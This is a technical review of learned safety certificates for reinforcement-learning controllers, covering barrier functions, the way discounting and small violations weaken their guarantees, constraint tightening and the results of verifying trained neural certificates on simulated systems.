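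Luo and Ma state in a footnote that they do not aim for end-to-end formal guarantees, because the algorithm depends on a non-convex search for the worst case and on uncertainty estimates from neural networks, and worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain for either. They also left larger state spaces as an open question, because accurate models became harder to learn there, even for the kinds of states in the training data.

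### Later work with learned models

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that scales to Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with a 17-dimensional state. To handle model errors, Dyna-SAuR measures how much the seven models in an ensemble disagree about each state and action, and trains a safety filter to avoid strong disagreement as if it were a crash. The filter trains entirely inside the learned model. As the agent collects data, the disagreement shrinks and the filter allows more actions.

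In one CartPole run, the researchers compared the model with the simulator on two grids of 81 by 81 states, with 32 actions at each state. Wherever the models agreed closely enough for a prediction to count as certain, the predicted next state was off by less than 0.01. This is better evidence of the model's accuracy than CRABS offered, but it covers only two slices of the four-dimensional state space and predictions one step ahead.

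Over ten runs on CartPole, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run. On both CartPole and Walker, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three methods it was compared with. It did not eliminate failures, and its stated aim is only to stay safe with high probability for a limited time, which is weaker than forward invariance. It also needed initial data from controllers without safety constraints, 30,000 steps on CartPole and 4 million on Walker.

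*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with dynamics that are random as well as unknown. Its algorithm learns a policy and a barrier function together, and changes an action when the barrier function indicates a violation. It aims to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and the bound improves as the agent explores. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists a valid certificate among the assumptions behind the guarantees in this field. Meeting that assumption is the hardest part of learning a certificate while exploring.

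### A value function as a certificate

The route without a model uses something that most reinforcement learning algorithms already compute. A *value function* V gives the total discounted reward that an agent can collect from each state. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, gave the agent a reward of 1 for every safe step and 0 for entering an unsafe state, which ends the episode. Under the best possible policy, the value then takes one of three forms:

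- at an unsafe state, V = 0;
- at a state from which the agent can stay safe forever, V = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ);
- at an irrecoverable state from which the agent can last at most k steps, V = (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a state that is safe forever has a value of 100, and a state that is 10 steps from certain failure has a value of 9.6.

If the agent can stay safe for at most H steps from any irrecoverable state, the value of such a state is at most (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), which is less than 1/(1 − γ). For any threshold R between these two numbers, the function h = V − R is positive at the states from which the agent can stay safe forever and negative at all others. From each positive state, some action leads to another positive state, so h is a valid control barrier function.

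In practice the agent has only a *critic*, a network trained to estimate the value. If the estimate is wrong by less than ε at every state, a threshold still exists as long as the errors on both sides together are smaller than the gap between safe and irrecoverable values:

2ε < γᴴ/(1 − γ).

For H = 10 and γ = 0.99, this allows an error of about 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. Tan and colleagues report 47 and call the bound very permissive. However, ε is the largest error at any state, which an average over samples does not reveal.

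Tan and colleagues tested the idea on CartPole with a deep Q-network, a critic that estimates Q(x, u), the value of taking action u in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards. It can serve as a safety filter without a model of the dynamics. If Q(x, u) is at least R, the filter allows the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q. They also proposed two measures of a learned certificate. *Validity* is the fraction of sampled states at which h satisfies the conditions, and *coverage* is the fraction at which h is zero or more. Both are needed because a function that certifies no states is perfectly valid. As validity rose during training, coverage tended to fall.

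An agent can score well on the usual measures of success in reinforcement learning and still learn a bad certificate. A plain network's own policy collected an average reward of 493 out of a possible 500, which means it balanced the pole for almost the whole episode, but the validity of the network's certificate was only 0.48. When that certificate filtered a policy of random actions, episodes lasted about 9 steps on average. This is probably because a policy that balances well rarely visits the states that random actions lead to, so its critic was trained on few of them.

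Tan and colleagues raised validity to about 1 with three changes. They limited the network's output to between 0 and 100, trained it to output zero on sampled unsafe states, and started episodes from more varied states. The sampled unsafe states filled a gap in the data, because an episode ends as soon as the agent enters the unsafe set and the agent never sees the rest of it. Even the best network still failed to keep the random policy safe in at least one of 100 test episodes. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the validity measure, which samples states and so gives only statistical evidence. They also note that an agent that learns such a certificate from scratch will probably have many violations first, which CRABS was built to avoid.

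Critics for three simulated walking robots were trained on recorded data instead. For two of the robots, data from a random policy gave the best results, better than data from an expert. The tests also used random actions, so the critic had to identify danger in the states those actions reach.

### Failures that discounting hides

The error bound is generous only when failures come soon. If a failure has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of zero, a state that fails after k steps has a discounted cost of γᵏ, and a state that is safe forever has a cost of zero. With γ = 0.99 and a failure after 500 steps, the discounted cost is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. A critic whose error is larger than this may give the failing state the same estimate as a safe one.

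The table converts these costs to the 0 to 100 scale that Tan and colleagues use. The last column is the largest critic error their theorem allows when H equals the number of steps in the first column.

| Steps until failure | Discounted cost | Value on the 0–100 scale | Allowed critic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 9.6 | 45 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 63.4 | 18 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 86.6 | 6.7 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 99.34 | 0.33 |
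| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 99.996 | 0.002 |

The threshold raises the same issue. Tan and colleagues set R = 50 in their experiments. An irrecoverable state's value exceeds 50 if the agent can last at least 69 steps before failing, so even a perfect critic would certify it. This may do no harm on CartPole, where the pole falls quickly, but it would matter on a machine that can drift for minutes towards a failure it can no longer prevent.

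The number of steps also depends on the step length the designer chooses. At position 6.01 with speed 4, where h = −0.01, the cart crosses the limit after 1.9 seconds even under full braking. With steps of 0.01 seconds, this takes 190 steps and the discounted cost is 0.15. With steps of 0.001 seconds, it takes 1,900 steps and the discounted cost is about 0.000000005, which is too small for any trained critic to detect, although the danger is the same.

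Eisele and colleagues trained Dyna-SAuR on CartPole with discount factors of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 and found no significant difference in failures or reward. This is only weak evidence against the concern about slow failures, because failures on CartPole come soon after the mistake that causes them. The researchers assume in their settings that a doomed state there fails within 10 to 50 steps. At 50 steps the discounted cost is 0.36 with a factor of 0.98 and 0.78 with 0.995, and both are easy to distinguish from zero.

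A discount factor closer to 1 gives distant failures more weight. With γ = 0.9999, a failure after 500 steps has a weight of 0.95. But the critic's errors also spread further back along a trajectory, because its training target for one state uses γ times its own estimate for the next. An error halves over about 69 steps with γ = 0.99, but over about 6,900 steps with γ = 0.9999.

### Critics that estimate the worst moment

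Many recent critics estimate the worst moment of the future instead of a sum over all of it. Let l(x) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative at unsafe states. The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin the agent will meet if it acts as safely as possible. It satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

where f(x, u) is the next state. In this equation a collision after 500 steps counts as much as one on the next step, so V is negative exactly when a failure is unavoidable. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes filters that learn such a value inside a *world model*, a network that predicts the future in its own compressed representation of camera images or other observations.

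Training usually brings the discount back, because the discounted equation is easier to solve by repeated updates:

V(x) = (1 − γ)l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

Suppose the margin stays at 1 for k steps and then drops to −1 whatever the agent does. The solution at the first state is V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive once k reaches 69, so even the exact solution, with no network error, classifies the state as safe when failure is unavoidable. Margins in real systems usually shrink as a failure approaches, which lowers V and reduces the problem. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) raises the discount factor for one of its critics from 0.85 to 0.9999. At 0.9999, V in this example would be positive only if the failure were at least about 6,900 steps away.

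*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies a critic of this kind to a humanoid robot with 29 joints. A second network acts as a filter, learning to make the smallest change to the proposed action that the critic rates as safe. The task policy then trains with this filter in place and receives only the task reward. If the critic rates no action as safe, the filter shifts the action towards the one with the least predicted harm. In simulation, the robot learned to give up its balance after a strong push and fall away from a person standing nearby.

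While walking in simulation, the humanoid had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. On a system like the cart, with one position and one velocity, the safety rate from recoverable states was 100%. The researchers still call the critic's output "a learned practical safety estimate instead of a formal certificate", because of the discount and the network's errors. They prove that a perfect filter loses none of the reward a safe policy could earn, but say this doesn't guarantee the same for the filter they trained. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reaches a similar result for any filter that is permissive enough. Both results are about reward, and neither shows that a trained critic correctly identifies which actions are safe.

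*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a filter meant to correct for critic errors during operation. A basic filter switches to a safe policy whenever the critic's value for the proposed action falls below a fixed threshold. This one also compares each estimate with a target computed once the next state is known, and takes the differences into account when deciding whether to switch. But the target depends on the critic's value at the next state, so the method can detect that two of the critic's estimates disagree, but not that both are too optimistic.

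### Training with a filter and then removing it

A filter must run whenever the machine does, and it needs good measurements of the state. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) asked in *CBF-RL* whether a policy could learn to behave safely from a filter and then work without one. They wrote their certificates by hand as formulas, so their experiments show the effect of training with a certificate without the errors of learning one.

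In the main test, a point robot crosses a flat area with obstacles to reach a goal. Its certificate is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. This distance is enough because the robot sets its velocity directly and, unlike the cart, has no delay in braking. During training, the filter replaces unsafe actions, and an extra reward term penalises the policy for proposing them. Yang and colleagues trained policies with both the filter and the penalty, with each alone, and with neither. They then ran each policy in more than 1,000 random environments and measured how often it reached the goal without a collision.

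| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without one. The filter had corrected its dangerous actions during training without penalizing the policy, so training did not discourage it from proposing them. The reward term did discourage them, and it accounted for most of the success without a filter. Even so, the best policy failed in about 7% of environments once the filter was off. Using a certificate only in training makes a policy safer, but the certificate's proof does not cover the policy when it acts without the filter.

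Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it without a filter. It avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, which a policy trained without the certificate could not do. These certificates describe only a simplified model of the robot, such as the motion of its base or of one foot.

The same work contains a theorem about using a continuous-time certificate in a simulation that moves in steps of length Δt. For the point robot, and under some technical assumptions, it gives

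h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h(x₀) − μ/(αΔt).

Here μ bounds the error from treating h as a straight line over one step. The last term goes to zero as the steps get shorter, but it is positive for any fixed step in which h curves. If α = 1, Δt = 0.01 and μ = 0.0001, a robot that starts at h = 0 is guaranteed only to keep h above −0.01.

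## What does a small violation do to the guarantee?

The safety proof works by induction, so it fails if even one state breaks the invariance condition. Suppose a system has 1,000 certified states, of which 999 lead to another certified state and one leads to an unsafe state. The certificate is valid at 99.9% of states, but anywhere from none to all of the system's trajectories could fail, depending on how many pass through that one state.

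### A leak that catches every trajectory

The same thing can happen in a smooth system with two variables, x and y:

dx/dt = −x

dy/dt = −y + 2exp(−(x/0.01)²).

A state is unsafe when y exceeds 1, and the proposed certificate is h = 1 − y. The exponential term is a narrow bump that equals 2 at x = 0 and is close to zero when x is more than 0.03 from 0. Outside the bump, both variables shrink towards zero and the system looks safe.

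On the boundary of the certified set, where y = 1, the certificate changes at the rate

dh/dt = 1 − 2exp(−(x/0.01)²).

The invariance condition requires this rate to be zero or more. It fails where the exponential is above one half, or |x| < 0.01√(ln 2) ≈ 0.0083, which is 0.83% of the boundary for x between −1 and 1. Inside the certified set, with α = 1, dh/dt + αh also equals 1 − 2exp(−(x/0.01)²) for every y, so the violation set is a thin vertical strip.

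Yet every trajectory leaves the certified set. Because x always shrinks towards zero, every trajectory eventually enters the strip and stays there. Inside the strip, the bump pushes y towards 2. Starting from (1, 0), the system enters the strip at about t = 4.8 and the unsafe set at about t = 5.7.

The table follows a large number of trajectories that start at y = 0, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1.

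| Time | Share inside the strip | Share already unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 6% | 3% |
| 3 | 17% | 7% |
| 4 | 45% | 19% |
| 5 | 100% | 52% |
| 5.7 | 100% | 100% |

Testing this certificate on sampled states would probably make it look nearly perfect. A hundred random samples of the boundary all miss the gap with probability 0.9917¹⁰⁰, or 43%. A hundred evenly spaced samples from −1 to 1 always miss it, because the two nearest to zero are at −0.0101 and 0.0101. Simulating whole trajectories works better here, because about half of runs that last 5 time units end in failure.

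But the gap can be much narrower. If the bump's width is 0.000001 instead of 0.01, there is a 43% chance that a million random samples all miss it. Every trajectory still leaves, and although the gap is 10,000 times narrower, the one from (1, 0) takes less than three times as long, leaving at t = 14.9 instead of 5.7.

Bounding the probability of failure therefore requires a limit on how strongly the dynamics concentrate the system's states, as well as on the size of the violation set. If a random state at time t is at most K times as likely to fall in any region as a uniformly sampled state, the chance that it lies in the violation set is at most K times the set's share of the state space. In the leak, K = eᵗ, which reaches about 120 at t = 4.8. The violation set's share is 0.83%, so the bound is then about 100%. Most useful controllers concentrate states on purpose. A car that holds its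 lane or a robot that returns to its dock spends most of its time in a small part of its state space, so it is far more likely to encounter a violation there than the violation's volume suggests.

### Small risks over many steps

In a random system, a certificate may leave a small chance of failure at every step. If the system leaves the certified set with probability p at each step, given that it is still inside, the probability that it has left within K steps is

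1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 0.1%, the total risk is 63% after 1,000 steps and 99.995% after 10,000. The humanoid controller that Zhang and colleagues built for FAITH acts 50 times a second, so it takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. To keep the total risk below 1% for an hour at that rate, p would have to be below about 1 in 18 million.

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an example of a system that no controller can keep safe indefinitely. The next state is the chosen action plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the safe set runs from −1 to 1. The best action is always zero, but the state still leaves the safe set at least 30% of the time at each step. The paper therefore bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps.

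Assuming a constant risk per step can be too pessimistic, because it ignores how far the system is from the boundary. Suppose h starts at its maximum of 1 and its expected value falls by at most 0.0005 per step. After 1,000 steps, its expected value is still at least 0.5. An older bound based on Ville's inequality shows from these facts alone that the risk of having left the set by then is at most 50%.

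Cosner and colleagues replace it with a bound based on Freedman's inequality, which also uses limits on how much h can vary in one step. If h never falls more than 0.01 below its expected value and its standard deviation is at most 0.005, their formula gives a risk below 1%. Small errors in h are therefore much less dangerous when h can change only a little in each step. However, the allowed decrease in h still adds up, and after 2,000 steps neither bound rules out a failure probability of 1.

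### A policy that looks for the errors

Training for reward may steer a policy toward the certificate's errors, an effect this section has so far left out. If the certificate wrongly permits an unsafe action that earns more reward than the safe alternatives, training makes the policy more likely to take it.

An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated safety cost tends to pick one whose cost the critic understates, even when the critic's errors are zero on average. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 actions that all have a true safety cost of 1, and the critic estimates each cost with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1. The lowest of the 100 estimates is about 0.75 on average, so the critic understates the cost of the chosen action by about 0.25.

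Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect in a version of soft actor-critic that penalises expected cost. They compared the critic's estimates with the average cost over 100 test episodes and found that the estimates were severely low. The policy often exceeded the cost limit. The underestimates also spread from state to state through the critic's training targets.

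Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found the same bias in two other algorithms. They computed each true cost from 1,000 episodes. Both groups studied limits on expected cost rather than certificates, but an agent that chooses actions using a learned certificate makes the same kind of selection.

Wu and colleagues also explain why errors matter more for safety than for reward. A reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but a cost estimate is compared with a fixed limit, so a small error can put it on the wrong side. The same is true of a certificate, whose fixed limit is h = 0. To address this, Wu and colleagues train several critics and use the average of their estimates plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so that disagreement raises the estimated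 cost. Gao and colleagues store the unsafe states the agent has met and raise the estimated cost of similar states, which considerably reduced violations in their experiments.

The FAITH experiments also test this more directly by training policies behind a safety filter. A point must stay between −1 and 1, and its acceleration is limited to 1 in either direction. The reward is highest at −2 and 2, outside the safe region, so a policy gains by getting past the filter. No safe policy can earn more than about −219.4.

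| Filter during training | Safe runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact certificate | 100% | −219.4 |
| Simplified model, gain 0.5 | 99.95% | −241.4 |
| Simplified model, gain 3 | 0% | −187.5 |
| Learned filter, fixed before the policy trains | 99.98% | −221.1 |
| Learned filter, safety penalty cut to a quarter | 0.01% | −208.2 |

The simplified model ignores the limit on acceleration. A filter of this type usually caps the speed at the gain times the distance to the boundary. Half a unit from the boundary, a gain of 3 allows a speed of 1.5, but stopping from that speed takes 1.125 units. A gain of 0.5 allows a speed of 0.25, which takes about 0.03 units to stop. The policy trained behind the filter with a gain of 3 left the safe region in every run and received more reward than any safe policy could. The policy behind the weakly penalised filter did almost the same.

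These results fit the idea that optimisation finds a filter's errors, but they do not isolate the effect of optimisation. The gap at a gain of 3 is so wide that almost any policy that tends to move outwards would probably go through it. The fixed learned filter is evidence against the idea, because a new policy trained behind it found almost no way through, although the filter was only approximately correct.

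A search over actions can also find the places where a learned dynamics model is too optimistic, which *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) calls *model exploitation*. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* gives an example with a simulated car, where the training data never showed the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the world model predicted what would happen if it did, the car jumped out of the region to a safe place in the next frame. A safety value computed in this model takes the best outcome over all actions, so driving into the forbidden region can count as an escape.

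Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, warns that optimisers seek out inputs for which a learned model falsely predicts complete safety. This does not seem to have been the main problem in his own experiments. His planner steers a simulated robot to a series of goals among hazards, and a learned barrier constrains every step of its plan. With a safety margin of at least 0.1 metres, between 93% and 98% of violations followed a plan that had failed the barrier's test. Most often, the planner had found no acceptable plan and had no fallback, so it carried out one that failed. A violation followed soon after 3% of the steps whose plan failed the test, compared with 0.04% of those whose plan passed.

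There is strong evidence that selection makes cost estimates too low. The evidence is weaker that training systematically steers policies toward errors in a reasonably accurate certificate, and the results with the fixed FAITH filter and Younger's barrier count against this second claim. Even so, an error rate measured under one policy may not hold for the next, because training changes which states the system visits.

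### When the error is small everywhere

An approximate certificate can still support a proof if its error is small at every state. Let s be a state and s′ the next one. In discrete time, a common form of the invariance condition is h(s′) ≥ αh(s), where α is now a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Suppose the trained function misses this by at most ε:

h(s′) ≥ αh(s) − ε at every state with h(s) ≥ −ε/(1 − α).

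Then a system that starts with h ≥ 0 never reaches a state with h below −ε/(1 − α).

The proof is another induction. Write m for ε/(1 − α), and suppose that h(s) ≥ −m at some step. Then

h(s′) ≥ −αm − ε = −αm − (1 − α)m = −m.

The bound therefore holds at the next step, and so at every later one. With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the floor is −0.01/0.1 = −0.1. In the worst case, h starts at 0 and falls to −0.01, −0.019, −0.0271 and so on, approaching −0.1 without passing it.

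The total effect of the errors stays bounded because α is less than 1, so each step removes a tenth of the shortfall left by earlier errors. If α were 1, the shortfall would remain, and 1,000 errors of 0.01 could bring h down to −10. With α = 0.99, errors of that size cannot bring h below −1. The inequality also has to hold slightly outside the certified set, down to h = −m, because the errors can carry the system there.

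Yang and colleagues' bound for simulations with finite time steps has this form, with the error of a straight-line approximation in place of ε. Cosner and colleagues give the same lower bound for systems with bounded disturbances. In continuous time, the condition dh/dt ≥ −αh − ε keeps h at or above −ε/α for any positive α. This is a simple case of *input-to-state safety*, the idea that a bounded disturbance can push a system only a bounded distance out of its safe set. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) is an early statement of it.

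This bound also holds for the leak. At x = 0, its certificate misses the condition by 1, so with α = 1, h cannot fall below −1. This means y can never exceed 2, which is exactly where every trajectory ends up. The outcome depends on how badly the condition fails inside the strip, and hardly at all on the strip's width. If the bump had a height of 1.05 instead of 2, every trajectory would still leave the certified set, but y would never exceed 1.05.

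The violation ε can also come from error in a learned model. If h has Lipschitz constant L and the model's predicted next state is never more than γ from the true one, then h differs by at most Lγ between the two states. A certificate that is exactly valid in the model therefore violates the condition on the real system by at most Lγ. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses this type of argument to construct a forward-invariant set for the real system from a barrier function on a compressed model. Allowing for model error matters because a safety value computed with a single model can overestimate real safety, even if the true dynamics lie within the range the designer considered plausible, as *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) proves.

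### Tightening the constraint

A floor of −0.1 is useful only if states with h between −0.1 and 0 are safe. *Constraint tightening* makes them safe by training the certificate for a stricter limit than the real one. If h is measured in metres and the real limit is at 10 metres, the designer can train the certificate for a limit at 9.9. The machine may then go past 9.9 metres because of the errors, but not past 10.

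He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, work out how much tightening a learned certificate needs. Their network estimates q(s, u), the value that h will have after action u in state s. The filter can then judge an action without a model of the dynamics. They assume that the estimate is within Δ of the true value for every state and action in the region of interest. With the sign of their functions reversed to match the convention here, they prove three results:

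- Without tightening, the system may break the real constraint, but by no more than Δ.
- If the certificate is for a constraint tightened by λ, and Δ ≤ λ, the system never breaks the real constraint.
- If from every certified state some action raises h to at least λ, and Δ ≤ λ/2, the system never breaks the constraint and the filter always finds an action it can allow.

The first two results assume that the filter always has an action to allow. The third removes this assumption by having the filter accept exactly those actions whose estimated q is at least λ − Δ. At every certified state, some action has a true value of at least λ, so its estimate is at least λ − Δ and the filter accepts it. Any accepted action has a true value of at least λ − 2Δ. If λ ≥ 2Δ, this is zero or more, so the next state is also certified and the argument repeats. With λ = 0.05, the estimate may be off by up to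 0.025. If the dynamics model used to build the certificate is also off by up to κ, and h has Lipschitz constant L, the requirement becomes λ ≥ 2Δ + Lκ.

The cart's exact certificate has no reserve of this kind. When h = 0 and the cart is moving towards the limit, full braking only holds h constant, so any error pushes the cart over. A certificate designed for weaker brakes would have a reserve. With a braking rate of 1.5 metres per second squared instead of the real 2, the certificate becomes h = 10 − p − v²/3, and full braking raises h at a rate of v/3. However, the certified set is smaller. At 4 metres per second, the cart must start braking 5.33 metres before the limit instead of 4.

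He and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, starting from 551 states near the edge of the certified set. Without tightening, several trajectories broke the constraints. With the version that should guarantee safety, almost all trajectories stayed within the certified set, but the theorem allows no exceptions. They attribute weaker results with one of their networks to the filter's optimiser, which did not always find the best solution. The theorem also depends on Δ, the largest error anywhere, and establishing Δ takes the same kind of proof over all states that an exact certificate needs.

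Too much tightening can also lower the reward or increase violations. On the simpler of Younger's two tasks, raising the safety margin from 0 to 0.5 metres cut the share of episodes with a violation from 57% to 7%, but the average reward peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 metres. On the other task, which had more obstacles, violations fell from 37% to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at 0.5 metres. At that margin, the planner's search ended without an acceptable plan nearby on 26% of steps because the margin had ruled out so many options.

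A fixed margin is also larger than necessary where errors are small, if the errors vary from place to place. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes an earlier result that a barrier in a world model's compressed representation keeps the real system safe if its margin is proportional to the model's error. It also points out that if the compression gives a safe state and an unsafe state the same representation, the filter can reject the unsafe one only by rejecting the safe one too, whatever its margin.

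### When the bad regions are tiny

The uniform bound allows violations everywhere, as long as they are all small. *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, 2018) proves a stability theorem for larger violations that occur only in tiny regions. The theorem starts from a function V that resembles a Lyapunov function but may rise in some places.

The theorem applies to a band of states where V lies between two positive levels, c₁ and c₂. Outside a bad set, V must fall quickly, with dV/dt < −aV for some positive rate a. The theorem also requires that

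- the dynamics and the gradient of V have finite Lipschitz constants;
- the system never stands still anywhere in the band;
- dV/dt is less than ac₁ everywhere, so V never rises too fast;
- each connected piece of the bad set has a volume of at most ε, which must be below a threshold set by the other constants.

The third requirement limits how serious a violation can be, so the theorem does not allow arbitrarily large errors even in tiny regions. The fourth applies to each piece separately, and there may be many pieces.

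The proof compares volumes. Since dV/dt cannot change abruptly, a state where V is rising must be surrounded by bad states out to some radius r. As the system moves through a bad region, a disc of radius r around it sweeps out a tube that lies entirely inside the region. The tube's volume is the area of the disc (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) times the length of the path. The region's volume is at most ε, so the path through it must be short, and because the system never stands still, it must leave soon.

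This argument would not hold for a path that circled inside the region, because the path would sweep the same volume repeatedly and could stay for a long time. But the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics limits how sharply a moving system can turn, and for a small enough ε the path is too short to close a loop.

V is falling when the system enters a bad region and when it leaves. V takes time to start rising and then to start falling again, so if the crossing is short enough, V falls overall. V can be temporarily higher only if the system is still crossing a bad region or started inside one.

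The conclusion is weaker than ordinary stability. In n dimensions, there are constants k₁ and k₂ such that every trajectory starting with

V < c₂ − k₁ε^(1/n) − k₂ε

never rises above c₂, and after some time stays at or below

V = c₁ + k₁ε^(1/n) + k₂ε.

The trajectory approaches the target's neighbourhood but may not reach the target. The term k₂ε allows for the temporary rises. The term k₁ε^(1/n) is a buffer that keeps the tube inside the band, and it equals the steepest slope of V times the radius of a ball with volume ε.

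In high dimensions, this buffer shrinks slowly as the bad region's volume decreases. In six dimensions, halving the buffer requires a volume 64 times smaller. A volume of 10⁻⁶ gives a factor of (10⁻⁶)^(1/6) = 0.1, compared with 0.001 in two dimensions, so a six-dimensional region with almost no volume can still be wide enough to matter.

Liu and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the system spirals towards the origin and V is the squared distance from it. The ring between distances 0.7 and 1 contains a disc of radius 0.01, about 0.02% of the ring's area, where V rises at a rate of at most 0.0128. Just outside the disc, V falls at about 1.28. The theorem narrowly applies, since the disc's area is 0.000314 and the threshold is about 0.00039. Liu and colleagues call the threshold rather conservative, mainly because the tube in their proof has a radius only about a fifth of the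 disc's.

The leak shows why the other requirements matter. Take V = x² + y², which falls at a rate of 2V far from the bump, so a can be at most 2. At the point (0, 0.9), V is 0.81 and rises at a rate of 1.98. The theorem would require a rate below 2c₁, which is at most 1.62 for any band containing that point. Narrowing the bump does not help, because halving its width makes the dynamics about twice as steep, which cuts the threshold to about a quarter, while the area of the strip only halves.

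For a learned controller, the dynamics include the policy network, so a network whose output changes quickly with the state also lowers the permitted volume of the bad set. In six dimensions, doubling a large Lipschitz constant for the dynamics divides that volume by about 64. Liu and colleagues suggest random sampling as one way to bound the volume of the bad set, but the samples do not give the Lipschitz constants or the largest rate at which V rises. Those values must hold throughout the band, just as the uniform bound needs an error limit that holds at every state.

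## How often do trained certificates fail when they are checked?

How much these limits matter in practice depends on how often trained certificates break their conditions, and how badly. Many checking programs cannot measure this, because they either prove a certificate valid or give no verdict. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) built a program that can also prove a certificate invalid, by finding a state on the boundary of the certified set where the system leaves the set. They know of no earlier method that could do this for ReLU networks, whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

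### Seven invalid certificates out of 24

Ren and colleagues trained barrier certificates for four systems with known equations and no actions to choose. They reported verdicts on 24 networks, of which 7 (29%) were invalid.

| System | State dimensions | Networks | Invalid | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | One layer of 128 units; two layers of 96 |
| Complex | 3 | 6 | 1 | Two layers of 64 |
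| Linear4d | 4 | 7 | 2 | Two layers of 16; two layers of 24 |
| Decay | 6 | 4 | 2 | Two layers of 10; two layers of 12 |

All seven break the invariance condition. The other 17 satisfy all three conditions.

Of the 11 networks with one hidden layer, 1 is invalid, compared with 6 of the 13 with two. If the seven failures were spread at random over the 24 networks, at least six would be in two-layer networks about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that a second layer makes failure more likely. On three of the systems, every invalid network is larger than all the valid ones with the same number of layers. The exception is Complex, where a network with two layers of 64 neurons failed and one with two layers of 96 passed. The number of flat pieces that make up a ReLU certificate's boundary does not explain the failures either, although the condition has to hold on every piece. The boundary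 of one valid network runs through 15,558 linear regions, while that of an invalid one runs through only 188.

A sample of 24 networks is weak evidence about trained certificates in general. Even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 13% to 51%, but the researchers chose the systems and sizes. They give only one result for each size, and training the same network again might produce a different one. They also give timings for a 25th network but no verdict on it. None of the systems has a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the "invalid" verdicts do not show how large the violations are.

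The four systems are also easy to certify. Every permitted starting state lies within 0.2 of the origin, and every unsafe state is more than 3.2 from it. Any trajectory at distance 2 from the origin moves inwards, so the handwritten function h = 4 − ‖x‖² is a valid certificate for all four systems. Training still produced invalid certificates. None of the seven failures means that a system is unsafe, because no trajectory from a permitted start can reach the unsafe set.

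### Almost-barrier functions for simulated cars

A certificate can fail on a tiny part of its boundary or on most of it. In their 2022 work on self-driving control, Qin and colleagues measured how much of the boundary they could certify. They call h an *almost-barrier function* if it has the correct sign on the safe and unsafe states and dh/dt is positive on the whole boundary h = 0 except for an exceptional part, where

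area of the exceptional part ÷ area of the boundary ≤ ε.

They acknowledge that this no longer implies safety. In the two-variable example of the previous section, every trajectory escaped through a gap of 0.83%.

They used soft actor-critic to train a driving policy, with penalties for straying from the centre of the track and for pointing the wrong way. Once the policy could finish laps without leaving the track, they trained h. A checking program divided the space around the boundary into small cells and computed a lower bound on dh/dt in each one. They relabelled the states that broke the condition, returned them to the training data, and repeated the cycle.

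| Simulated car | Target speed | Inputs to h | Retraining rounds | Boundary certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic model, no sliding | 30 m/s | 3 | 50 | 99.05% |
| Dynamic model, tyres can slip | 10 m/s | 2 | 440 | 86.4% |
| TORCS, a detailed racing simulator | 20 m/s | 2 | 587 | 91.14% |

Retraining made a large difference. The first barrier for the dynamic model violated the condition on more than half of its boundary.

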